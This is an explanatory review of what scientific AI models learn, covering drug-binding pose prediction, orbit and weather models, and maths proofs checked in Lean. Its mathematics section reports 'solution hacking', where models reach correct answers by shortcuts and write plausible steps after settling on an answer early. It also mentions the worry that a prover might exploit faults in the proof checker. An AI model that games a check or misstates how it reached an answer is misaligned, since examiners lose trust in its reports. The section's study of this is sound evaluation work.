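Many drugs target G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), which sit in the outer membrane of cells. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 structures from GPCR families that were missing from its training data. The model predicted the main part of the receptors accurately, but its top-ranked pose was right in only 37% of cases, even with a looser limit of 2.5 Å. In 55 cases it put the ligand in the wrong place altogether. Many of these ligands bind at a secondary site, but the model placed them in the main pocket.

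Unfamiliarity can't fully explain why models put ligands in the wrong pocket. The blog post *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* describes a study by the drug company AstraZeneca of 16 proteins that each have ligands for both a main and a secondary site. The models' training data probably included all of these structures, yet the models often put the secondary-site ligands in the main pocket. Most archived structures of these proteins show a ligand in the main pocket, so a model can do well in training by choosing it every time.

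In their own set, Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and resemblance to the training data. But they compared receptor sequences and ligands separately, so they did not test whether the training data contained a similar ligand in a similar pocket in the same pose, as Škrinjar and colleagues did. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with Boltz-2, its poses were better than the older model's mainly for the 73 structures that its newer training data could have included. On the other 180, it was not significantly better.

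A wrong pose can spoil later work. Chemists often use a predicted structure to start a free-energy calculation. This calculation simulates the forces between atoms to estimate how a small change to a ligand affects its binding. The researchers chose 14 series of related ligands for which the calculation matched laboratory results when it started from the measured structure. When it started from the structures Boltz predicted, it failed for seven of the 14.

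The calculation worked for two series even though the pose was wrong. In one, Boltz had turned the ligand by 180 degrees, but the chemical changes were all on a central, symmetrical part that still had the right parts of the protein around it. In the other, oilier ligands bound more strongly, so a calculation could rank them without the correct contacts. A team that took this success as proof that the pose was correct would have been misled as soon as it changed another part of the molecule. *BoltzOmics* similarly warns that Boltz-2's estimates of binding strength can be accurate when its predicted contacts are not.

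Zhang and colleagues also repaired some poses. Physics-based docking recovered a good pose for 45 of 84 ligands that Boltz had put in roughly the right place but in the wrong pose. After more thorough refinement, 13 of the 14 series had at least one starting structure that was close to the measured pose and succeeded in the free-energy calculation, up from five. Choosing that structure from up to 25 candidates requires laboratory measurements for comparison, which a new project may not have. Most of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells the refinement software, so an independent test would be useful.

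### Models that predict binding without a pose

Some models skip the structure and predict whether a drug will bind using the protein's sequence and a text description of the drug. These models produce no pose to inspect, so researchers need another way to find out what the predictions depend on. Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ISAAC*, examined what three such models depend on, using kinases whose pockets earlier researchers had mapped.

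They changed some of the amino acids in the pocket and recorded how the model's output moved, then changed the same number outside it. If *m* is the median change in output over many such edits, the score is:

score = |*m*(pocket)| / (|*m*(pocket)| + |*m*(elsewhere)|)

The researchers edited the protein sequence by masking amino acids or swapping them for chemically similar ones. A model that responds equally to edits inside and outside the binding pocket scores 0.5, and one that responds only to edits inside it scores 1.

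| Model | AUROC | Score, both kinds of edit | Score, masking | Score, swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

DeepDTA had the highest AUROC, but TAPB responded most to the binding pocket, a difference that a team choosing by AUROC alone would have missed. TAPB's design lets it focus on the parts of the protein relevant to the drug.

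The models may use the pocket despite their low scores. The pocket edits were close together in the sequence, while the other edits were scattered along it and could disturb more of the patterns a network uses. Large changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the median. Comparing the models is safer than interpreting any one score, since all three received the same edits. But TAPB's lead was small when the researchers masked amino acids, and as with the rebuilt pockets, nobody measured whether the drugs would bind to the edited proteins.

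### Decisions in a drug project

A plausible pose is weak evidence that a molecule binds, because co-folding models produce poses for non-binders too. Judging by the dopamine receptor results, a team that bought 100 compounds because AlphaFold 3 gave them confident poses could do little better than a team that picked at random from the same list. Docking and Boltz-2 are better tools for choosing compounds, and the blog post on co-folding also advises against using it for large searches.

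The pose is also a poor guide to drug resistance. If a tumour acquires a mutation that blocks the pocket, a model may still show the drug in its old position, and a team that relied on the pose could keep developing a drug that no longer works. Boltz-2's potency estimate may show the direction of the change, but for dasatinib it understated the loss of potency about 34-fold. Only a laboratory test on the mutant protein can show whether the drug still works.

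When choosing which part of a ligand to enlarge, a chemist might reject a larger group because the predicted pocket has no room for it, even though the real protein would move a loop out of the way, as Mac1 sometimes does. Škrinjar and colleagues also warn that a small chemical change can alter a ligand's pose even in a familiar pocket, and that the models would probably still give the old pose with high confidence.

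The predictions are most dependable for a ligand already known to bind, in a pocket with many published structures of similar ligands. Chemists can reasonably use such a predicted pose to choose which variants to make first, because a wrong pose wastes a few weeks of chemistry and the next crystal structure will reveal the error. The model's confidence score also helps identify correct poses. In the GPCR study, more than 75% of poses were correct when the score for receptor-ligand contact was above 0.95, and the ligands that the model wrongly moved to the main pocket consistently scored below 0.80.

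For a less familiar protein, the pose can still suggest an experiment. If it shows the ligand touching a particular amino acid, a biologist can change that amino acid in the real protein and measure whether binding weakens. Masters and colleagues made the same intervention on a computer, but here the effect is measured rather than predicted. The biologist would also need to check that the altered protein still folds, since an unfolded protein would lose the ligand wherever it had bound.

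## Whether models that predict orbits and weather have learned the physics

When researchers altered binding pockets on a computer, they could not be sure what the real molecules would do. Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test because physicists know the law behind them:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *F* is the pull between a planet and its star, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits precisely in the early 1600s without this law, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law later explained why the orbits are ellipses and applied to problems that Kepler's method could not solve. A neural network that predicts orbits well could be relying on something like Kepler's method or something like Newton's law.

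### Training on simulated orbits

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position from all the earlier ones. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network chose a bin for each, much as a language model chooses a word.

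Although the network received no masses, velocities or forces, it predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that kept the planet in place.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalised from a few examples of a new task. Testing it on more orbits would not have shown whether it worked like Kepler or like Newton, since either approach would predict them correctly. When data are scarce, every learning method favours some patterns over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should favour patterns that depend on the system's state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities and determines where the planet goes next.

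To run the probe, the researchers first invent a simple quantity, a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state. They calculate it at one point in each of 100 orbits and fine-tune a copy of the network on the results, meaning that they continue its training on the new task. They do this for 100 different quantities, which gives them 100 copies. Each copy then predicts its own quantity for the same set of new orbits. Finally, the researchers compare the predictions for pairs of orbits, *x* and *x′*:

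similarity = −(average over all copies of [prediction for *x* − prediction for *x′*]²)

Every copy should give nearly the same value to two orbits in nearly the same state, whichever quantity it learned. For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple "oracle" model, which receives the true state.

Unlike the oracle, the transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Networks trained on moves in the board game Othello had a related fault. They kept little information beyond what they needed to predict the next move. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often produced an incorrect board with the same legal next moves as the real one.

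### The formula for the force

Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the network had learned the force. They fine-tuned it on orbits from our solar system, labelling 1% of the points with the true force, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, and ran the search on five samples.

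| Source | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, and doubling the star's mass doubles the force. Three of the five formulas do not contain distance. In the first, the last factor grows with distance and shrinks as the star's mass, *m*₂, increases. The formulas show that the network's predictions followed no consistent law, but they are not laws the network had worked out, because a formula search will return something odd for any set of poor predictions. The search could find Newton's formula, since it did so on all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

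The comparison with the oracle is slightly unfair, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, and the network was given only paths. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data, so only the effect of distance was left to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Its formula was *m*₁/e^*r*, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

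Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave them the positions and 10 of the 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training text, so the difficulty was recognising where it applied. Newer models may do better.

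### Whether the probe damages the network

Fine-tuning a network to reveal what it knows could destroy that knowledge, because fine-tuning changes the network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and found evidence of this. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, which estimates the force as a fixed weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with only 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's own force predictions.

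A weighted sum of the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the network had partly converted positions into forces. Internò and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning undid this because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. With so little variety, the network could reduce its error without encoding speed and distance, and its encoding of both weakened. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's estimates gave a 1/*r*² term plus a leftover term.

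Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The original networks predicted a simulated supernova poorly, and the linear probe's correlation with the gas's internal energy was about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, but it did so because the network learned the energy from the new labels.

The linear probe's estimates were still off by about 25% on average, far less precise than a physical law. The network also may not use the information the probe found, as with the shortcut detectors for X-rays. In practice, the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer who fine-tunes such a network for a new physics task gets poor results whether the network never had the knowledge or lost it during fine-tuning.

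### Training choices that lead to Newton or Kepler

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, these are unrelated symbols, and the network has to learn which are neighbours. The network that Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only roughly, so its internal map turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances, let alone an inverse-square force.

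Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simulated planets orbiting a fixed sun. They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates, but small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the training positions taught the networks to correct such errors. The last change was to limit how many past positions a network could see. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time step Δ*t*:

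*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) − Δ*t*² × *GM* × *r*(*t*)/|*r*(*t*)|³

In this equation, *r* is the planet's position measured from the sun, and *M* is the sun's mass. The first two terms carry the planet forward in a straight line at its current speed, and the last bends its path towards the sun.

The researchers used linear probes to check what each network had encoded, and scored each probe by *R*², the share of the variation it accounts for.

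| Past positions visible | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the short view had encoded Newton's force almost perfectly, and the one with the long view had encoded Kepler's ellipse. The long view also gave more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A team choosing between them by forecast error would therefore have rejected the network that encoded the force.

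The sun's mass was the same in every simulation, so these results cover the effect of distance but not of mass. The researchers also knew in advance that two positions were enough and that force was the quantity to look for, neither of which an astronomer in 1600 would have known. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did yield Newton's law of gravity, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

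In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu defends the Keplerian network, which predicts a planet's path by continuing its ellipse. Liu argues that many people can catch a ball without knowing any equations, and that for a single task, several theories may predict equally well. To tell the theories apart, Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, such as chaotic motion, where there is no ellipse to continue. By this argument, an ellipse is a good reason for predicting where Mars will be next year, though it would be a bad one if a passing star disturbed the orbit.

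In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but added physics to the training. They trained one network to also predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its squared position error averaged 0.14 over three training runs, compared with 1.08 without the extra task, although the runs without it varied widely. In a larger comparison, training on a decoy quantity that is not conserved gave better forecasts than training on angular momentum in two of five runs, so the physics may not explain the whole improvement.

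Forces improved less. After fine-tuning, the average cosine between the force vectors and the true direction was 0.54 for the best version and 0.34 for the plain network, where 1 is perfect agreement. Better forecasts did not always mean better physics, since angular momentum drifted more in the network with the most accurate orbits than in a less accurate one.

### How a weather model learns

Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models learn from past weather instead. Most train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the task as:

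*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *N*(*x*(*t*))

A weather-forecasting network takes the current state of the whole atmosphere and outputs the atmosphere's state at a later time, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. Forecasters feed the output back in to look further ahead, so a ten-day forecast with a 24-hour step takes ten passes. Forty years of six-hourly data provide about 58,000 examples, few of which show a once-in-a-century storm.

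AI weather models match or beat the best physics-based models on common measures for up to ten days ahead. They also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. Leading forecasting centres now use them operationally, including the global model described in *AICON* (2026). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has developed its own, AIFS.

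### Disturbing an artificial atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran intervention tests on Pangu-Weather, a model trained on ERA5. They started from a seasonal average of the atmosphere, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. At each step they subtracted the change the model would have made to this average, so that the atmosphere would stay the same unless disturbed. They then added a local disturbance and watched it spread. They expected the whole globe to respond at once, because nothing in the training forces effects to travel at a realistic speed.

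When researchers warmed part of the tropics in the model by 0.1 °C a day, waves spread gradually into both hemispheres over 20 days, in the pattern that theory predicts. A disturbance over the North Pacific in winter grew into a storm with realistic fronts, and a similar one in summer produced a much weaker storm. In a third test, the researchers lowered the pressure surface in one place but left the air at rest. Wind began to blow towards the low, then turned clockwise until, after about six hours, it blew around the low. The Earth's rotation turns wind this way in the northern hemisphere.

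In the last test, weak areas of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they began more than about 5 hPa below their surroundings (normal air pressure is about 1,013 hPa). When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a disturbance that had grown rapidly died away instead. Hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour, so the model's output changed as it should.

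Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model encodes realistic physics, but their comparisons were mostly qualitative, and they did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. They also built the storm disturbances from statistical patterns in past weather, so those tests were closer to the model's training data than the smooth background suggests. The dry hurricane and the motionless air are stronger evidence because ERA5 contains nothing like them.

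### The missing butterfly effect

Small errors in a weather forecast grow, and the smallest grow fastest at first. An error in a single thundercloud can multiply within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements.

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed this with their own networks, in which small errors of every size grew at the same slow rate. If errors double every *T* days, the time before an initial error *ε* reaches a harmful size *E* is:

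time = *T* × log₂(*E*/*ε*)

If *T* is two days, making the initial error a thousand times smaller (about ten halvings) would extend a useful forecast by about 20 days. In physics-based models, errors that small grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so most of the gain disappears. A space agency that used an AI model to estimate the benefit of more precise satellites could therefore greatly overestimate it.

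Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to work out past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier states, and the physics equations soon become unstable when run in reverse. Yet one network was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

They attribute both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions. From such data, a network can learn how small motions usually affect large ones without learning how quickly errors in the small ones grow. To test this, they compared the official versions of Pangu-Weather, which use different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, which captures faster changes, small errors grew much as they do in a physics-based model, but its forecasts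 were useful for only 2.0 days.

As with the orbits, more physical behaviour came with worse forecasts. The 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, which gives ordinary errors more chances to build up. Some of its rapid error growth also looks artificial, because the model created more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains. The researchers do not claim that it reproduces the real butterfly effect.

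Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues tested four of them, with 50 forecasts each, from a single starting date in June 2021. In all four, differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should. But the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of these differences at small scales. Three of them, GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, also failed to transfer energy from small motions to large ones in the expected way. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines physics equations with learned parts, did transfer the energy but had too little of it at intermediate scales.

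### Storms and records beyond the training data

A weather model that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect may still forecast tomorrow's weather well. Events stronger than any in the training data are a more immediate danger. In 2025, Sun and other researchers trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet with and without tropical cyclones of category 3 or above, then tested them on category 5 storms, the strongest kind. All versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the version trained without strong cyclones from any region could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. Versions trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin had some skill there, presumably because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

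*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Several studies have also found that physics-based models do better than AI models on record-breaking weather.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) disputes that last finding, arguing that the earlier studies compared different kinds of single forecast. Suppose there is an 80% chance that tomorrow will reach 35 °C and a 20% chance that it will reach 41 °C, in a town where the record is 40 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average, 36.2 °C, which is below the record. A single run of a physics-based model gives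 one possible outcome, which will sometimes be 41 °C. The AI model could therefore look worse on record days even if it had learned the exact odds.

When Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, the AI models predicted extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat, better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every lead time examined. They also missed fewer heat records, and weather-station measurements confirmed the results.

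This does not necessarily contradict the cyclone experiment. A record for one town may be an ordinary summer day somewhere else, so a model's training data can include many examples of similar heat. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in every part of the world from the training data, which left no similar storms to learn from. Drug-design models likewise became less accurate as protein-ligand complexes became less like those in the archive. Heat that exceeds anything recorded in a comparable climate would be a harder test than a local record.

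Recent results for cyclones are also encouraging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and a third model, FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models it classes as operational outperformed the physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than globally. But the range of storm intensities they predicted stayed close to that in ERA5, even after further training on other data. ERA5 comes from a model whose grid of about 31 km is too coarse to capture the core of an intense cyclone, so forecasts that match it can underestimate the strongest winds.

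### What a forecaster and a physicist can conclude

Forecasters have good reason to use these models every day. The models' average accuracy has been measured on a huge number of real forecasts, and a farmer planning a harvest does not need a model that reproduces the butterfly effect. But rare events barely affect an average. If a model's typical error is 2 °C and it is wrong by 8 °C on ten record days out of 10,000, those days raise its average error by only 0.006 °C. An agency that issues evacuation orders should therefore score extreme events separately, using ensembles. It should also keep a physics-based model running for storms unlike any in the training data. The equations apply to those storms too, although forecasts based on them can also be wrong.

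A physicist can draw a narrower conclusion from the same accuracy. Pangu-Weather's response to dry air shows that it has captured something about how hurricanes grow. But its slow error growth is a poor guide to the real atmosphere, and we know that only from theory and physics-based models. In the orbit experiments, too, researchers could recognise the force inside a network only because they already knew Newton's law.

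The models can still suggest what to investigate. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would make it turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found changes that produced a storm with a Sandy-like track and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Before emergency planners on the US East Coast prepare for such a storm, a physicist could run the same starting conditions through a physics-based model to check whether it is possible.

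## Mathematics and science problems: correct answers, valid derivations and machine-checked proofs

Unlike the networks that predicted orbits and weather, language models write out their working when they solve a physics or mathematics problem, so a reader can check the method as well as the answer. But most tests of scientific reasoning score only the final answer, which a model can get right by guessing.

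In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking. In one of their examples, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose unstretched length is zero. The problem was meant to test whether it could derive the shape from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck, wrote that it remembered the shape was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The shape is a parabola, so the model received full credit.

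### What counts as a hacked solution

Ren and colleagues define a solution as hacked if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, the model uses a shortcut instead of the skill the problem targets. The shortcut may find or confirm the answer, but it doesn't provide a valid, independent derivation.

The researchers turn this into three questions. Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem was meant to test? Does it bypass the skill rather than use it in another legitimate way? Does the reasoning show only that a candidate meets some of the conditions, without establishing that it is the answer?

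Two chemistry solutions both identified a metal salt by trying candidates, but only one was acceptable. In that one, the model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to rule out other metals. In the hacked solution, the model recalled thallium sulfate and checked only that it is 81% metal by mass. Its answer was correct, but it didn't rule out alternatives such as thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), because it never calculated their percentages.

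### How often models do it

Ren and colleagues collected 300 solutions by three models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. An AI auditor had marked 107 as suspicious and 193 as clean. One expert with a PhD in the subject labelled each solution without seeing the auditor's verdict. The published percentages cover 293 solutions, of which the experts judged 103 (35.2%) to be hacked. The sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so the 35.2% is not an estimate of how often the models take shortcuts.

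For a larger count, the researchers used the majority vote of three language models. The vote matched the experts' labels on 75.4% of solutions. It wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%) and missed 40 of the 103 hacked ones (39%). An AI judge can overlook a missing step when the text is fluent. One model's solution reported an exhaustive check that a number was prime, and an earlier version of the judge accepted this. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

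Ren and colleagues treat the panel's figures as lower bounds because its misses outnumbered its false alarms. But that balance depends on how common hacking is. If only 100 of 1,000 solutions were hacked, a judge with these error rates would catch 61 of them and wrongly flag about 152 others, giving a total more than twice the true count. False alarms are probably rarer outside the labelled sample, which included extra clean solutions that looked suspicious. When the researchers corrected the earlier judge's counts for how they had chosen the sample, the estimates rose in all three subjects. The panel therefore probably undercounts hacking on hard problems, but its figures are not strict lower bounds.

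The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The two higher rates include some weak, older models, and fall to 16.1% and 26.3% with only the newest model in each family. All these rates also count shortcuts that led to wrong answers, which the definition excludes. The table shows how many correct answers the panel flagged for five of the eleven models tested on the competition and expert-level problems.

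| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini both overtake it once the flagged answers are removed. Gemini's flag rate of 8.2%, the lowest of the eleven models, is partly due to the voting rules. Gemini was on the panel and could not judge its own work, so its solutions counted as flagged only if both other judges flagged them, while GPT-5.5's needed only two votes out of three.

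The researchers also tried forbidding shortcuts. In the strictest version, they told three models to state a planned derivation first, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and give up if they couldn't solve the problem rigorously. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and not flagged fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, although the models also produced fewer sound solutions.

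### Six consecutive primes

In Ren and colleagues' main example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number, *N*. The model took the sixth root of *N*, about 200,162, because the primes had to be close to it. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, then multiplied runs of six primes until one product equalled *N*. The researchers class this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended number theory and verified "only that the discovered candidate matches the given product".

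But matching the product is enough, because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order (unique factorisation). A smaller version of the problem is to find two consecutive primes whose product is 899. The square root of 899 is just under 30, and 29 × 31 = 899. There is no need to look for a second pair, because no other primes multiply to 899. In the same way, if six primes multiply to *N*, no other set of primes does.

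The thallium solution lacked this kind of guarantee, since more than one salt could in principle be 81% metal. A reader can fully confirm the primes answer by dividing each of the six numbers by the 86 primes below 447 to check that it is prime, then testing the numbers between them the same way to check that the model didn't skip one. The primes solution may bypass the skill being tested, but it establishes the answer, so it doesn't meet the researchers' own definition of a hack.

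The search was good enough for someone who needs the factors of *N*, because it produced them with a complete justification. It is less useful to an examiner, who already knows the six primes and wants to find out whether the model can handle other problems. Searching near the sixth root works only because the primes are so close together. It would be hopeless for a 32-digit number made of two primes of very different sizes, so success here is weak evidence of a general ability to factor numbers.

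Conversely, a model that reproduces a textbook proof from memory has justified the result but given little evidence that it could have found the proof. Some shortcuts provide neither a justification nor evidence of that ability. Asked for the longest possible tour of 1,038 points on a circle, one model stated a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. The answer was correct, but a formula that holds for small cases can fail for larger ones. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every integer *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

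Someone measuring a model's ability also has to check whether the written steps produced the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* that models taking shortcuts often settle on an answer early and then write plausible steps to support it. Someone who only wants a justified result can check the steps without knowing whether they produced the answer.

### How Lean checks a proof

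Correct reasoning matters most in a proof, because the reasoning is what mathematicians are asking for. Before November 2026, most of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and computers had confirmed it in trillions of cases. A model's answer of "true" would have added nothing new. They wanted a proof, and a computer can now check one written in a suitable formal language.

Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. Its checking program, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from a definition, a rule of logic, a stated assumption or a theorem it has already checked. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an author starts from the definition, which gives *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*. Then:

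*a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*)

The first step uses substitution, and the second uses the distributive law. The result is twice a whole number, so it is even by definition. If the author had ended with 2*mn*, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because no rule turns 2*m* + 2*n* into 2*mn*.

Authors rarely write every small step. They use commands that search for the missing steps, or an AI model that writes the whole proof. The kernel checks the result, so nobody has to trust the search or the model, and a proof that passes is valid even if it was found by trial and error.

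Proof writers can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Translating a long proof into a language that a computer can check used to be very slow. For the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, it took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

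Lean could check a derivation of the elastic rope's shape in the same way, starting from the law of elasticity. Only measurement can show whether a real rope obeys that law, so in science a checked derivation justifies a conclusion only as far as its assumptions hold.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, lie on one particular line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines.

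Within a day, Lean's users had certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
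4. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Another danger is that an unfinished proof can look complete. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) shows that an author can type "sorry" in place of any missing step, and Lean will provisionally treat the step as proved. Checkers therefore list every assumption behind a theorem. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

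The communities used several checkers because a kernel is itself software and can have faults. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents had found faults in Lean's kernel earlier in 2026. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit such a fault instead, which would be solution hacking against the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. Breitner had nonetheless supervised Claude in writing a checker, along with a mathematical proof that the checker cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. That checker accepted the Riemann proof. A fault in the software that runs the checker could still cause an error, so the communities also used a version in another programming language, where the same fault is very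 unlikely.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

A kernel can't detect when a formal statement differs from what its author meant to prove. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The code looks right, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement.

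A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone fixes the problem with zero but accidentally adds the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *aⁿ* alone is larger than *cⁿ*, so the theorem has a one-line proof, which Lean would accept under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem". A misleading label in a hospital's records causes the same trouble, because the check compares the output with the wrong target.

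There was little risk that someone had adjusted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to suit a proof, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the statement well before anyone had a proof.

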